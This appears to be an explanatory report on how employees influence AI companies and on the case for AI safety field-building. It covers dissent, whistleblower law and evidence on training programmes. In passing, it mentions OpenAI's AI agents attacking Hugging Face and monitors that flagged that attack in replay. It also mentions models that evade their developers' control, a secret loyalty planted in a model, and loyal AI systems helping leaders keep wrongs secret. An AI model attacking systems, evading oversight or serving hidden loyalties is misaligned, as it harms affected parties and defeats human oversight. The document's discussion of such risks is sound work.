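| Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, 2023 | Anthropic published rules for handling riskier models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar ones within about a year. | A company can influence its rivals. How much ordinary staff contributed is unclear. |
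| OpenAI's superalignment team, 2024 | OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, but reportedly never gave it access. Senior members resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. | Even a public promise to a safety team may not hold. |
| Inoculation prompting at Anthropic, by 2025 | Anthropic used the method in training its production models. | Safety research can change how a company trains, especially when the change is cheap. |
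| OpenAI's political activities, by 2026 | Employees raised concerns in public and in private. OpenAI responded with clarifications and commitments. | Staff can get an answer from management. Commitments still need checking. |

The public record of what employees achieve from inside is probably biased. Someone who quietly persuades a manager to delay a release usually can't publish the story, while someone who fails and resigns can write an essay about it, so the lack of documented successes is only weak evidence that there are none. Companies may bias the record the other way, because they have a reason to advertise any decision that looks responsible.

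The cases suggest that employees have more success changing a company's methods than its strategy, unless very many of them act together. An applicant can test this at a particular company by asking the safety team to name a decision it changed in the past year and what the company gave up as a result.

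## Refusal, disclosure, resignation and joint action by employees

An employee who can't persuade a company's managers can still put pressure on them. Doing so can end the employee's career, and it is often hard to tell what the pressure achieved.

### Six forms of dissent

Suppose an AI company has promised to test every new model for the ability to help make weapons. A launch is running late, so an executive tells staff to skip the test and report that the model passed. An engineer who learns of this could respond in several ways.

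| Form | What the engineer does | What gives it force | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a task | Won't write or sign the false report | The company needs this person's work | A manager can ask someone else |
| Raising a concern internally | Tells a manager, the safety team or the board | Somebody with authority may want to know | That person may be the one responsible |
| Whistleblowing | Reports it to a regulator or another authority that can investigate | The authority can compel answers | The law protects only some reports |
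| Leaking | Gives confidential documents to a journalist or another outsider, usually in secret | Publicity | Little legal protection, and the documents may help rivals or attackers |
| Resigning with a public statement | Quits and explains why | People tend to believe someone who gives up a good job | Confidentiality agreements still apply |
| Acting jointly | Gets colleagues to sign, refuse or resign together | The company can't easily replace many people at once | Somebody has to take the risk of starting |

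American law mostly distinguishes whistleblowing from going to the press, although everyday speech does not. An engineer who sends a document to the state attorney general may have legal protection, but probably wouldn't have it for sending the same document to a newspaper. The law also protects some reports made only within the company.

### Why leaders depend on their staff

A company's leaders need their staff to do the work and to keep quiet about it. Many employees usually have to refuse before the work stops. If a launch needs 60 of a company's 100 engineers, it can still go ahead when 40 refuse. One refusal is enough only if the person has a rare skill or a formal power, such as signing off on a safety test. Secrecy is easier to break, because any one employee can disclose the work.

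Suppose n people know about a wrong, and each independently has a 2% chance of disclosing it at some point. The chance that it stays secret is 0.98 to the power n. The last column of the table shows how the result changes if one of them is much more willing to disclose it than the others.

| People who know | Chance of secrecy if each has a 2% chance of disclosing | Chance of secrecy if one of them has a 50% chance instead |
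|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 42% |
| 35 | 49% | 25% |
| 100 | 13% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Automation removes this check by reducing the number of people involved. If AI systems loyal to the leaders replaced 90 of the 100 people, the chance of secrecy would rise from 13% to 82%. Each remaining person would then matter more. One person willing to disclose reduces the chance of secrecy by 40 percentage points in a group of ten, but by only about six in a group of 100.

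Assuming that people decide independently overstates how likely a large group is to leak. People at one company share managers, contracts and a culture, so they may all be fairly willing to talk or all be unwilling. Suppose everyone's probability of disclosing is equally likely to be 4% or zero. The average is still 2%, but the probability that 100 people keep the secret is now 0.5 × 0.96¹⁰⁰ + 0.5, or about 51%. People in a large group may also wait for somebody else to speak. If that reduces each person's probability to 0.5%, 100 people keep the secret 61% of the time.

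Leaders also choose whom to tell, so the ten people left after automation would probably be the most loyal of the original hundred, and even 82% may be too low. The model also counts any disclosure as the end of secrecy, although a company can easily deny one anonymous claim. A story that five people confirm is much harder to deny, which is another reason large groups are harder to silence.

### Protests against military work

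In 2018 Google employees learned that their company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

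The Google employees' protest against Project Maven is probably the clearest success for dissent at an AI company, because Google gave up a contract it had been defending. But journalists and outside academics were also criticising the project, so the staff may not deserve all the credit. The employees never got the broader promise they wanted, since Google went on doing other military work. Other contractors carried on with Maven, and in February 2025 Google dropped the rule against weapons from its principles. The protest changed Google's conduct for several years, but it probably had much less effect on the Pentagon's capabilities.

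The Pentagon could replace Google because other companies were willing to do the work. In February 2026, employees at Google and OpenAI tried to prevent a similar substitution. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use and threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would make military contractors avoid its products. In an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees asked their own leaders to refuse the same demands. They argued that the Pentagon was counting on each company's fear that another would give in.

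The Pentagon carried out its threat, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. Altman said the agreement respected the same two limits, and the company tightened the wording on surveillance a few days later. The signatories failed to keep the companies united, though they may have influenced the terms. Any influence is hard to gauge because Altman had said before the deal that he shared Anthropic's limits, and OpenAI was also facing a backlash from customers.

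### The staff who brought back Sam Altman

The most powerful joint action yet by an AI company's staff weakened a check on its chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

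The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone, so staff risked little by leaving. Many also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Investors wanted Altman back too, and might have got him reinstated without the letter. Some of the 90% of staff who signed may have privately disagreed, since it was awkward to be one of the few who hadn't signed.

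Employees' power is a check on whomever they oppose, so people who build it up to restrain a chief executive may one day find that it protects the chief executive instead.

### A right to warn

*A Right to Warn*, an open letter from June 2024, had far fewer signatories. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to stop using contracts to suppress criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous channel for reporting concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked the companies to promise not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

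The letter followed news that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign away their right to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's 13 signatories, had refused to accept those terms when he left that spring, although he expected to lose his equity. OpenAI had already apologised and promised not to enforce the terms by the time the letter appeared, so Kokotajlo and the reporters who covered the story deserve more credit for that concession than the letter does.

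The controversy probably had more effect on legislators. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) think it helped convince many legislators that existing law had gaps. AIWI, a group that supports insiders at AI companies, lists California's SB 53 among the laws and bills that followed. The letter was only one influence on that law, which grew out of an earlier bill and a report by a state working group.

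Platformer complained that the signatories called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. The letter was weak evidence of recklessness, but people bound by confidentiality agreements can hardly publish the details, and the signatories were complaining about those agreements.

### When the bosses sign too

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) says that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It soon had 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* later put the number above 1,200.

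The letter's signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. An OpenAI engineer who signed was agreeing with the company's chief scientist, so signing was not dissent, if dissent means opposing the people in charge. No company had to give up anything as a result. The letter was also policy advocacy, whereas *We Will Not Be Divided* was addressed to the signatories' own employers.

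The statement may still have made later dissent easier. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Engineers who privately want to slow down now know, as do their managers, that more than a thousand colleagues and rivals have said something similar in public. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved, which is more than the statement called for.

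Leaders moved in the direction the signatories wanted. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by early October Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and Altman had backed the plan. But Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause in June, before the letter. OpenAI paused some training that summer, but Altman attributed the pause to its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The staff may have pushed their leaders, or the leaders may already have been moving that way and welcomed a letter that asked someone else to create the means of slowing down.

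### Warnings and dismissals at OpenAI

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Twenty Democratic members of Congress gave this account in a letter to Altman on 29 October, citing *The New York Times*. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that when OpenAI ran its new monitors on a replay of the attack, they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That test had the benefit of hindsight, but it suggests that the two employees were right about an important problem.

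Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports the company's statement that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what each of them had done.

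OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found Signal chats, set to disappear, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected that the researchers had leaked model designs. It had particular reason to worry about leaks because the police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

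The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies gives a separate explanation for each of them:

- Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its policies for work with outside investigators while Korbak was METR's contact, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. He later said he was told that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).
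- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter describes this work as known to board members and senior executives, and says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it she asked for the access to end, but the IT department failed to remove it. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

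They also deny being the source of a news story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and point out that the story undermined their work. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Both accounts could be largely true. OpenAI may have had clear written rules that its safety staff routinely bent with their managers' knowledge, and then started to enforce them. In that case the dismissals would have followed the policy and still been unfair. An outsider would need to see the rules as they stood in September, any approvals from managers, and the messages to judge. Disappearing messages are a common privacy setting, but they may have erased evidence that would have cleared the researchers.

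OpenAI has faced a similar accusation before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher it fired in 2024, said the company told him that a memo he had written about its security was the reason it fired him instead of warning him. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz concludes that if Aschenbrenner's account is true, the firing looks like retaliation against a whistleblower. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

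Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, other staff may now be less willing to speak. Korbak and co-authors say former colleagues are now afraid to do things that used to be a normal part of the job, because nobody knows where the limits are. In the secrecy model, this fear lowers the 2% figure for everyone at once. The members of Congress asked Altman to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information, and to say whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising such concerns.

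### What the law protects

The three researchers probably couldn't have claimed whistleblower protection, whatever their motives. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, said California law protects people who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who tell private outsiders or the press. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes him as saying that disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't have legal protection. One reason for a limit is that a disgruntled employee could otherwise give trade secrets to competitors and call it whistleblowing.

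California's general whistleblower law covers only reports of lawbreaking, and so few laws govern AI that this leaves a serious gap. A company might not clearly break any law by releasing a model that its own testers think could cripple a power grid. SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap for companies that train the largest models. The table draws on Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) and on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

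| | What SB 53 protects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Contractors, and employees with other duties |
| What they report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules | Smaller dangers, and the lawful activity of the federal government |
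| Whom they tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Journalists, independent evaluators and safety groups |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Employees need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but they don't have to prove it.

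Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to each person who makes a report, and tell directors and officers about the reports every quarter, leaving out any director or officer accused of wrongdoing. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

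The definition fits loss of control much better than concentration of control. Suppose an engineer discovers that the chief executive has had a secret loyalty planted in a model. There may be no foreseeable single incident that would kill 50 people. The engineer could argue that the model would evade its users' control, or that the scheme breaks some other law, but either argument might fail in court. If officials were concentrating power by lawful means, SB 53 would offer even less protection.

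The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would protect reports of substantial dangers nationwide and make contracts that waive this protection unenforceable. It would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. Existing federal law already protects employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, when they report fraud against shareholders. That could help an employee who knows their company has misled investors about its safety record.

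These laws mostly help employees after the damage is done. An employee who wins a lawsuit may still have gone years without a salary, and one on a work visa may have had to leave the country. SB 53 also offers no reward, unlike US securities law, under which 444 whistleblowers have been awarded more than $2.2 billion since 2012, by Bullock and Arnold's count. AIWI directs insiders to free legal advice and tells them not to wait for a crisis. That is sensible because whom an insider tells first can determine whether the law applies.

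### Leaving or staying

David Robinson left OpenAI within days of the three dismissals, though Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that no connection has been reported. He had worked there for three and a half years and says he led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI's method of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

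OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It had good reasons to do this after the Hugging Face attack, so it is unclear what Robinson's resignation added. His essay publicly criticized the company's whole approach, and because he had documented its launches, the criticism was more convincing than an anonymous leak could have been.

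Resigning ends a person's contribution to work they think is harmful and makes it easier to criticise the company openly, but it removes a potential witness. In the group of ten where one person has a 50% chance of disclosing a wrong, the chance that it stays secret is 42%. If that person resigns before the wrong happens, the chance that the remaining nine keep it secret is 83%.

The people who leave over safety are often those most likely to have spoken up had they stayed. Nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on long-term risks left in the several months before August 2024, according to Kokotajlo, cited in Fortune (2024). He knew the staff well but wasn't neutral, since he had resigned over the same concerns. Unless OpenAI replaced those who left with equally outspoken people, its leaders had fewer insiders who might challenge them.

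A public resignation can make up for this if it encourages others. If it raised the nine remaining people's chances of disclosing from 2% to 10% each, the chance of secrecy would fall to 39%, slightly lower than before the most willing person left. That is a lot to expect from one essay, particularly if colleagues have just watched the company dismiss people.

Staying also has a weakness, because the 50% chance may not last. Someone who keeps quiet about a small wrong this year so they can expose a large one later may be used to keeping quiet by then. If the chance has fallen to 2%, the person is no more of a check than anyone else.

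The case for staying also depends on what the person still gets to see. A safety researcher who reviews every launch may be the only one able to report a faked test. If managers have moved the researcher to harmless projects and stopped inviting them to launch meetings, the researcher will see little worth reporting, and much less is lost if they resign.

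## Field-building: the argument that helping others multiplies impact

A researcher can do only one person's work, so someone who brings ten capable people into AI safety might achieve more than they would by doing research themselves. Many people in the field think more of their colleagues should try this.

### What field-builders do

Field-building means finding, training, connecting and supporting people who work on AI safety. 80,000 Hours' 2026 career review *AI safety fieldbuilding* also counts managing researchers and explaining AI risk to the public. These activities overlap with field-building but contribute in different ways.

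A research manager raises the output of people who are already in the field. If a manager makes ten researchers 15% more productive, the field gains the work of one and a half researchers without anyone changing career. Field-building differs from public advocacy, which tries to change what a large audience believes or what a government does. Many videos about AI risk do both, because they lead some engineers to apply for courses, which is field-building, and some viewers to write to their legislators, which is advocacy.

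Some field-builders write and teach courses. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that began as reading groups in Cambridge in 2021, runs free online courses for groups of students. Others match newcomers with mentors. SPAR, a remote programme run by Kairos, does this for research projects and expected to accept well over 500 people in its latest round (Kairos, 2026). Kairos also holds residential workshops for about 30 people at a time and supports students who organise campus groups. The Tarbell Fellowship teaches writers about AI and pays them a stipend while they work in newsrooms.

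Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) collects accounts of how such work changed people's careers. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance. A careers call with 80,000 Hours put Nanda in touch with safety researchers, which made the work seem like a realistic career. Marius Hobbhahn developed a research plan and found colleagues at MATS, a research mentoring programme, and says that Apollo Research would not exist without it. Bergal chose these cases because they went well, so they show how field-building can work but not how often it does.

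### Four things that have to be true

For field-building to do more good than direct work, four premises have to hold at least roughly:

1. One field-builder can bring in several people.
2. Those people would not have come anyway.
3. Their work is about as valuable as the field-builder's own would have been.
4. Posts exist for them.

In the simplest version of the argument, someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life nearly doubles their own lifetime impact. Bergal calls this the naive case, because it depends on how good the person's own work would have been and how easily they can persuade people as talented as themselves.

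Each premise can be partly true. Suppose a field-builder brings in ten people in a year. Two of the ten would not have come otherwise, each does 70% as much good as the field-builder would have done, and half the posts they take would otherwise have stayed empty. The gain is

10 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.7,

or less than one full-time worker. That looks worse than doing the work directly, but the recruits may stay for years. If they stay for five, the field-builder's one year has produced 3.5 years of work.

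The second premise is often a matter of timing. Friends at Oxford perhaps got Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance grants, to take AI safety seriously six months sooner, Brewer told Bergal. If Brewer would otherwise have followed the same path half a year later, the friends deserve credit for only six months of work rather than a whole career.

The fourth premise, that recruits will find jobs, is easy to overlook. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* estimates that about 2,000 people work full-time on AI safety and argues that the world needs 100,000 by 2030. Someone would still have to fund and manage the other 98,000 or so jobs. A few recruits create their own, as Hobbhahn did, but most need an employer.

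### How many careers BlueDot can take credit for

80,000 Hours illustrates the argument with BlueDot, which had seven staff. BlueDot's courses had reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom had gone on to full-time AI safety jobs. 80,000 Hours reasons that even if the courses made each person who took such a job only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would be responsible for nearly 100 careers.

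If a course raises participants' chances of entering the field by a tenth, about 91 of every 1,000 who enter do so because of the course. For every 100 who would have entered anyway, the course adds ten, and ten out of 110 is 9.1%. If it raised their chances by only 2%, the figure would be about 20 in 1,000.

The 10% is a relative increase, meaning that the average student's chance of getting a safety job rose from about 13% to 14.3%. An increase of ten percentage points would be a much stronger claim, because it would mean BlueDot was responsible for 700 of the 1,000 careers.

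The table also shows what happens if other people, equally good, would have filled half the posts.

| How much the course raised each person's chance | Careers due to BlueDot | Per member of staff | Careers if others would have filled half the posts | Per member of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 13 | 45 | 6.5 |
| 2% | 20 | 2.8 | 10 | 1.4 |

Even the lowest figure is above one career per staff member, which narrowly supports 80,000 Hours' view that the staff probably achieved more this way than they would have in direct work. It acknowledges that a full calculation would have to include course facilitators outside the staff, alumni who will leave the field, and students who will find safety jobs later. Including the facilitators matters most for the bottom row, where sharing the credit with even a few of them could bring 1.4 below one.

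Nobody measured the 10%, and there is reason to suspect the true figure is low. If BlueDot is right that about 2,000 people work full-time on AI safety, roughly half of them have taken its courses. When a course becomes a normal first step into a field, many of its students will already have been planning to enter it.

These figures are also averages, so they don't measure what one more employee would add. BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports that more than 10,000 people have now taken its courses and that it plans to grow to 50 staff within 12 months. The 50th employee will probably add much less than the first seven did on average, since the courses already exist and the keenest students have found them.

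### Bergal's case for moving people out of research and policy

Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, on a team that gave away more than $150 million in 2025 to increase the number of talented people working on catastrophic risks. In a March 2026 post, Bergal argues that many of the marginal hires at the larger safety organisations, including METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and Anthropic's safety teams, could found a field-building organisation or join one early, and would do more good there.

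The argument for field-building is strongest for people who are easy to replace in their present jobs, because nobody else may be available to start a new training programme. Bergal adds that even programmes and events that aren't outstanding often change people's careers, so competent organisers can expect some success. Videos and essays are riskier because most reach hardly anyone, though a few reach enormous audiences.

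Bergal has no rigorous way to compare field-building with direct work and relies partly on experience. In 2021 Bergal spent half of each week on technical safety grants and half on field-building grants, and came to think the field-building team had several times as much impact. The difference looks smaller now because the available technical projects have improved.

Bergal funds field-building and so might be expected to favour it, as might 80,000 Hours, which endorses the claim and receives money from Bergal's team. Support from the leaders of Redwood Research is more persuasive, because Redwood is one of the organisations that would lose recruits. Buck Shlegeris, its chief executive, isn't sure how many of these people could build such an organisation, but thinks those who could should strongly consider it. Ryan Greenblatt, its chief scientist, agrees that people undervalue field-building,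 but also wants people who do direct work to spend more time on it, because each activity helps the other.

Not everyone can follow this advice, because recruiting only helps if somebody eventually does the work. The field seems far from the point where too many people are recruiting. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, published by Kairos in April 2026, estimates that a few thousand people do safety research and a few hundred do everything else.

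Some people who could do field-building are afraid to try. 80,000 Hours says that moving from direct work into field-building is generally easier than moving back, and that people outside the field may not see why the work matters. A commenter on Bergal's post thinks talented people exaggerate the risk of trying, and suggests that funders promise up to five years of modest payments to anyone who tries, fails and can't find another decent job. The commenter expects that most would find one within months, so the promise would cost little.

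Another commenter asked what the recruits give up, having met dozens of people with experience in other good causes who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills. The BlueDot calculation counts each new safety career as a gain and ignores what the person would have done instead. That may hardly matter for a recruit who would have gone into finance, but it could cancel much of the benefit for one with ten years' experience in public health. Someone replied, though, that two doctors had moved from public health to AI risk and were doing exceptional work.

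### If AI soon does the research

The most serious objection is that training newcomers may help too late. A commenter who expects AI to surpass the top human experts in 2028 estimated that about half of those who start in AI safety over the following year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers. The commenter would already give less priority to introducing complete beginners to the field.

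The strength of this point depends on how long training takes. The table compares the 12 months of direct work that the field-builder gave up to recruit ten people with what those recruits would produce if AI made their research worthless two years after they started training. The recruits' combined work is again taken to equal 0.7 of the field-builder's own.

| Training time | Useful months left for each recruit | Gain in months of the field-builder's own work |
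|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 17 | 12 |
| 18 months | 6 | 4 |

If AI took two years to arrive, a field-builder would roughly break even when recruits needed only short training, but would waste most of the effort when they needed long training. If it took five years, even recruits who needed 18 months of training would produce a gain of about 29 months.

Bergal replied that training is often short. Bergal has seen people, including some university students, begin useful work less than a year after getting involved, and thinks the objection applies mainly to programmes for schoolchildren. Kairos has become more optimistic for the same reason. In 2024 it estimated that the best people in its programmes would take one to three years to have an impact, and by late 2026 it had cut that estimate to five to nine months.

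The new estimate covers only the most promising participants, such as the top tenth at SPAR. Kairos attributes the change mostly to greater urgency, which leads more people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. They start sooner, but they will have given up a lot if advanced AI takes longer than they expect.

Other replies questioned whether newcomers need to compete with AI at research. One argued that AI safety work does most of its good by helping people understand the situation and by building tools that help countries and companies coordinate. The original critic conceded that the objection applies much less to policy and communications, but expected that newcomers who know little about AI safety will end up managing teams of AI agents, and that another AI agent will soon be able to do that job as well.

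The objection is therefore a strong one against long research training for beginners, at least if AI improves as fast as the critic expects. It is much weaker against a three-day workshop for experienced professionals, who already have skills they can use within weeks.

### Two thousand research fellows and three hundred others

Most training programmes prepare people for research. In an April post, Kairos counted about 20 research fellowships, in technical subjects and policy, which it expected to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026. It found only about seven fellowships for other work, with around 300 places split among journalism, entrepreneurship, government, communications and campus organising. Only an estimated five to ten people a year went from a fellowship into a field-building job.

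The research figure is partly an extrapolation from data that ends in late 2024. It may also count some people more than once, because people typically go through several programmes on their way into research.

There are seven or eight research fellows for each non-research fellow, but the existing workforce is tilted towards research to about the same degree, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that the field trains too many researchers. Applications are better evidence. According to the same post, a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract zero to five, despite hundreds of applications. 80,000 Hours reports that the think tank IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few from qualified people for a job helping to run the fellowship.

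Kairos has an interest here too, since its post announced a new programme for generalists, people who can run projects and organisations. Still, the pattern in the applications is what we would expect if the fourth premise holds much better outside research. When 30 qualified people already want a research job, training another makes a difference only if that person turns out better than the rest. But if nobody qualified wants to run a fellowship, one suitable recruit fills a job that would otherwise stay empty.

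This favours programmes that train managers, organisers and communicators, or that open new kinds of work as Tarbell does, over another introductory research course. Kairos thinks returns have fallen most for researchers outside the top 10%, so a research programme can still be worth running if it finds exceptional people. It can also steer some of its participants into these other kinds of work. MATS, for example, now has a stream for founders and field-builders, led by BlueDot's chief executive, Dewi Erwan. Its suggested projects include recruiting winners of maths olympiads and speeding up the growth of a neglected part of the field.

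The shortage may already be easing. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first round of a programme for generalists run by Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. If half of the 27 participants went into field-building, the yearly supply from fellowships would more than double. Kairos also reports that many people have begun to move from research into generalist work since April. The April figures are therefore already out of date, and anyone planning a programme for next year would do well to ask employers which posts they can't fill now.

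Work to prevent concentration of control needs a different kind of field-building because it offers so few jobs. Most graduates of a large course would not find one. A field-builder could do more by bringing together, say, an auditor, a security engineer and a lawyer, and helping them find money to start a team.

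## What is known about whether training programmes work

The case for field-building depends on recruiting people who would not have entered the field anyway, into posts that would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good. Most training programmes publish a placement rate, which is the share of graduates who now work in the field, but no evidence on either point.

Suppose a fellowship trains 50 people and 40 of them get safety jobs, a placement rate of 80%. If 30 of the 40 would have found such jobs anyway, and employers would have filled five of the other ten jobs equally well without the fellowship, it added five workers, or one for every ten people trained. If it got the 30 into safety work six months sooner, it also added 15 person-years of work, which the placement rate doesn't measure.

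### Asking people what influenced them

The easiest evidence to collect is people's own accounts of what influenced their careers. In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies and safety organisations. One question asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, without offering a list. Asya Bergal reports that 60% of respondents in 2023 named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. Of the 329 respondents, 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named an effective altruism conference. Only six people named MATS, which was still small.

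Unprompted answers are better evidence than choices ticked on a list, but the survey mostly reached people who were already in the field, so we can't use it to calculate the university groups' success rate. The 82 respondents who named a group could have come from groups that reached 500 students or 50,000. An influence may also have been important without being decisive, and the funder was partly evaluating its own grants.

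MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 of them, or 46%, replied. Of those who replied, 78% worked on alignment (49% in jobs or internships and 29% as independent researchers). The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

In the same survey, 78% of alumni with publications said that their work "possibly" or "probably" would not have appeared without the programme. MATS combined the two answers, although someone who says "possibly" may mean a one-in-five chance. Thirty per cent of alumni would have come without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month at the time. One critic takes this as a sign that they would have found a way into the field anyway, but it could equally mean that they expected to gain a lot from the programme.

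A smaller follow-up by MATS covered the programme's spring 2024 extension, which had 36 participants. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 22% were doing some related work.

In 2025 MATS surveyed its alumni again and received 123 replies. An unsigned online analysis covers 106 of them, but its conclusions don't match its own table:

- According to the text, between 50% and somewhat over 80% of respondents work at AI safety organisations. In the table, the share is between 83% and 100% in every cohort.
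- According to the text, alumni mention skills less often than connections and credentials. In the table, skills come first with 32 mentions, ahead of a stronger CV with 30 and connections with 24.
- For one cohort of 18 people, the table puts 94% at safety organisations and 100% at frontier AI companies, which is possible only if nearly everyone counts as both.

Successful alumni are more likely to reply, so the 2025 survey shows at most that many of those who answered still work in the field.

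### Following people's careers

Using public profiles avoids the problem of missing replies. Christopher Clay collected the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that about 80% still worked in AI safety. Clay extracted some of the data with AI tools, judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and calls the figure only a rough indication. The sample includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field may well leave it out.

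Clay's figures on repeat fellowships are more reliable. Of the fellows, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, and 11% had done one afterwards. This makes it easy to count the same success several times. One commenter on Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* had been through the camp, an online alignment course and two rounds of MATS before working as an independent researcher. All three programmes could include that career in their placement rates.

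The assessment of AI Safety Camp, published in January 2024, goes further than Clay because it tries to estimate how many participants would not have entered the field otherwise. The camp puts people interested in AI safety into small teams, each with a research mentor. Its organisers commissioned the assessment from Arb, whose directors had attended the camp themselves. Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 participants from three online camps and found 21 who had published nothing on AI beforehand but had published something since, not counting their camp project. Removing those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight who had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

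They also surveyed participants from all the camps and got 24 replies, about 10% of the total. Four respondents said the camp had been pivotal. The table shows the cost per new researcher under each way of counting, assuming the camp takes 100 people and spends $60,000 to $300,000 a year.

| Who counts as a new researcher | Share of participants | Cost per new researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who first published after the camp | 20.8% | $3,000 to $14,000 |
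| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 16.7% | $4,000 to $18,000 |
| First-time authors without earlier research experience | 7.9% | $8,000 to $38,000 |
| The same survey respondents, if the camp changed nobody who didn't reply | 1.6% | $37,000 to $187,000 |

Holton, who led the investigation, expected virtually all participants to be on their way into the field already, but several clearly were not. His best guess is that 5% to 10% of participants become safety researchers because of the camp. By comparison, a one-year grant to an existing researcher costs about $80,000.

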